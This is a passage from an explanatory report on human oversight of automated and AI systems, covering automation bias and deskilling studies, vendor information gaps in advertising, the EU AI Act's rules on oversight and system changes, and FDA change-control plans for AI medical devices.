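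Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a failure does harm. If shutting down is cheap and simple, it should happen automatically. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if none exists and the possible harm is unacceptable, the process should not be built. For slower failures, operators can run the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce unknown faults, so training has to cover general problem-solving as well as set responses.

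### Evidence from people who work with automation

*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure for the loss of skill, which Bainbridge's paper does not. Four Polish centres had begun using a system that highlights possible growths during an examination. The researchers compared examinations done without the system before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may account for part of it.

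People also watch automation less closely when they have manual tasks to do at the same time, an effect researchers call automation complacency. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on it. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system handled the engines. They noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who had only the engines to watch missed very few failures.

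Parasuraman and Manzey also reviewed automation bias, the tendency to follow a decision aid when it is wrong or to overlook a problem it has not flagged. Both experts and novices show this bias, and training and instructions do not reliably prevent it.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured this bias in 27 radiologists, who assigned mammograms to the standard categories of cancer risk. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

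| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures make it possible to estimate when a human check helps. Let a be the share of suggestions that are right, c the chance that the supervisor corrects a wrong one, and w the chance that the supervisor replaces a right one with a wrong one. Accuracy after the check is

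a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c,

which exceeds a only if (1 − a)c > aw. For the very experienced radiologists, c is 0.455 and w is 0.177, so the check improves the result only if fewer than 72 per cent of suggestions are right. With a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, it would reduce accuracy to 80 per cent. Radiologists would probably overrule such a system less often, so this overstates the harm, but they might also catch fewer of its mistakes. An operator should measure both rates before counting a human check as a safeguard.

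Some remedies have worked in experiments. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept a suggestion, such as having them decide for themselves before they see it. Among 199 participants, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did. Participants rated the most effective designs worst, so a firm that chooses tools by user satisfaction would tend to reject them. In simulated flight, giving volunteers manual control for ten minutes improved their monitoring afterwards, which supports Bainbridge's suggestion of regular hands-on work.

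### When the vendor holds the information

A well-trained supervisor can still fail for lack of information. In advertising, the vendor defines the proxy, runs the controller and reports the results. Suppose an advertiser is paying $48 per recorded sale and lowers its target to bring the cost down to $40. In the same week, the vendor changes its attribution method and begins crediting advertisements with 20 per cent more sales. The reported cost falls to $40 even if lowering the target had no effect. Without notice of the change, the advertiser will conclude that the lower target worked.

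Vendors have reasons for withholding information, some of them good. The table sets these against an operator's needs.

| What the operator needs | Use | Vendor's reason for withholding it | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy's definition and notice of changes | Separating a change in measurement from a change in results | Rivals could copy the method and fraudsters could exploit it | A dated, general description of each version |
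| Records of individual actions and results | Checking totals and finding groups with poor results | Users' privacy | Totals for groups large enough to hide individuals |
| Access for testing the model | Unit tests and stress tests | Repeated queries could help a rival copy the model | A limited number of test queries, or an outside auditor |
| Control over who receives the treatment | Holdouts | Lost revenue and engineering work | Experiments that switch whole regions on and off |

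None of these reasons justifies hiding the date of a change, because a date reveals neither the method nor anyone's personal data. Vendors also have a less respectable reason for secrecy, which is that a firm that earns money from advertisements gains little from evidence that the advertisements do not work.

Independent measurement matters most because the operator can often do it without the vendor's help. In the example, the shop's own sales records would show that total sales had not risen. The managers of the cooling plants were in a stronger position than most advertisers because they could compare the controller's reported results with meters in their own buildings, and switch the controller off if the two differed.

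### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will give some operators a right to part of this information. In the Act, the "provider" is the vendor and the "deployer" is the firm that uses the system. The relevant duties apply to high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products, and systems used for listed purposes in eight areas, such as employment, education and critical infrastructure.

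Most of the controllers discussed so far fall outside this category. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, a system meant solely for performance optimisation has no safety function. A cooling controller that only saves energy would therefore probably fall outside the rules, even in a building where overheating could harm people. Advertising bids are not on the list either, though targeted job advertisements are. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally high-risk, but a company that turns one into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

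The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. They postpone the high-risk rules because technical standards and national preparations were late. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, the rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028.

The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 13 will require instructions to state a system's tested accuracy, the known circumstances that affect that accuracy, and any changes the provider has planned. The Act lets public authorities obtain much more, including full access to training and test data, and source code if other checks prove insufficient. A deployer who suspects a fault may therefore have to persuade an authority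 to investigate.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that supervisors be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but the experiments suggest that awareness is not enough. A vendor might try to satisfy this clause with a warning in the manual, although the article also requires effective oversight. The article sets no minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch. A deployer can measure that share by mixing recorded cases with known errors into a training exercise. Bainbridge warned against making a live system fail more often for this purpose, because its operators would stop trusting it.

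Article 15 addresses performative feedback by requiring providers of systems that keep learning after sale to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a hiring system wrongly gives low scores to all applicants without degrees, retraining cannot correct the error unless the company interviews a small random share of them. The article names no method or test, and it leaves unclear whether a prediction counts as biased if it is accurate only because people acted on it.

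### Changes that need a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the AI Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The provider need not repeat tests on parts that the change does not affect.

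Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider fixed them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. The provider must also have assessed them at the outset, according to the explanatory text in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 128 Reassessment of conformity in the event of significant system changes*.

For most recalibrations, it is unclear whether the change is substantial. Schnurr describes a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. The retailer might retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, or lower the score needed for the shortlist through a menu supplied by the vendor. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Each change could alter the error rates for different groups of applicants, and whether it is substantial depends on what the first assessment covered. In June 2026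 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on this. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in the answer, but the paper's examples show a real gap in the rules.

This uncertainty could discourage useful corrections. A deployer that makes a substantial modification takes on all the legal duties of a provider, so a retailer that notices drift may prefer to leave the cut-off alone. Vendors can choose how broad a range of changes to assess at the start. A broad range leaves room for later recalibration, but the vendor has to show that the system is acceptable throughout it. For most stand-alone systems, the vendor makes this judgement itself, because Article 43 requires an outside body only in some cases, mainly involving biometrics.

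Even a planned change to one system can disrupt another. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software to estimate each patient's risk before surgery, and a second system uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. Suppose patients with an estimated risk above 10 per cent get more sensitive alarms, and an update lowers the estimate for a group of elderly patients from 12 to 8 per cent. The new estimate may be more accurate, but these patients now get less sensitive alarms, although nobody has changed or retested the alarm system.

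Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and, where relevant, to analyse its interaction with other AI systems. The original Act set a deadline of February 2026 for binding rules on the monitoring plan. The amended text replaces those rules with guidance and a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for stand-alone systems apply. Providers do not have to run a randomised experiment or use a measure that the vendor does not control.

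Osborne Clarke's text also shows that providers and deployers must keep automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be too short for recalibration. If an employer can judge a new recruit only after a year, but the log is deleted after six months, the employer can no longer link the system's score to the result. Where privacy law allows, operators should keep logs until after the outcomes are known.

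### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews planned changes to medical devices before they happen. Under a law passed in December 2022, the maker of a device can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the changes described in it without a new application. The FDA's guidance on plans for AI software, final since December 2024, asks for three parts:

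- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for making and testing the changes, which covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

Suppose a device flags possible strokes on brain scans, and the plan allows its maker to retrain it on scans from new hospitals. The protocol might require the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of strokes detected to lie above 90 per cent, with no rise in false alarms. If the new version detects 92 per cent of strokes in the test, the maker needs about 710 scans of real strokes to meet the detection requirement. With 200, the margin of error would be nearly four percentage points, too wide to meet it. If a version fails, the maker should not release it under the plan.

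Passing the test is weaker evidence if the maker has tried many versions. A version whose true detection rate is exactly 90 per cent of strokes has about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. If the maker tests 20 such versions on separate sets of scans, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. A good protocol therefore limits the number of attempts and keeps the test scans away from the engineers who train the model. It also compares each update with the version the FDA first authorised. If each update were compared only with the previous one and allowed to lose one percentage point, ten updates could lose ten points without any failing.

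A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it gives the device a new intended use. Changes to the plan itself generally need one too.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | FDA change plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the planned changes | The vendor, for most stand-alone systems | The FDA, before the maker can use the plan |
| Who tests each update | The vendor | The maker, under the authorised protocol |
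| Main duties of the system's user | Supervise, monitor, keep logs and suspend use if a serious risk appears | None under the plan, which binds the maker |

The FDA's approach is the stronger check on recalibration, because an outside body examines the test before the maker has a result to defend. It is also narrower, since it covers only medical devices and works only if the maker knows in advance what it will want to change. A sudden, unforeseen drift may need a correction outside the plan, and the old version may have to stay in use or be withdrawn while the maker applies for permission.

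Neither regime sets a correction gain or a waiting time between updates, so vendors and operators still have to choose them. An authorised update still needs local testing, because a hospital's scanners and patients may differ from those in the maker's test. Before relying on the update, the hospital should run the new version alongside the old one on its own scans and have specialists check the cases where the two disagree.
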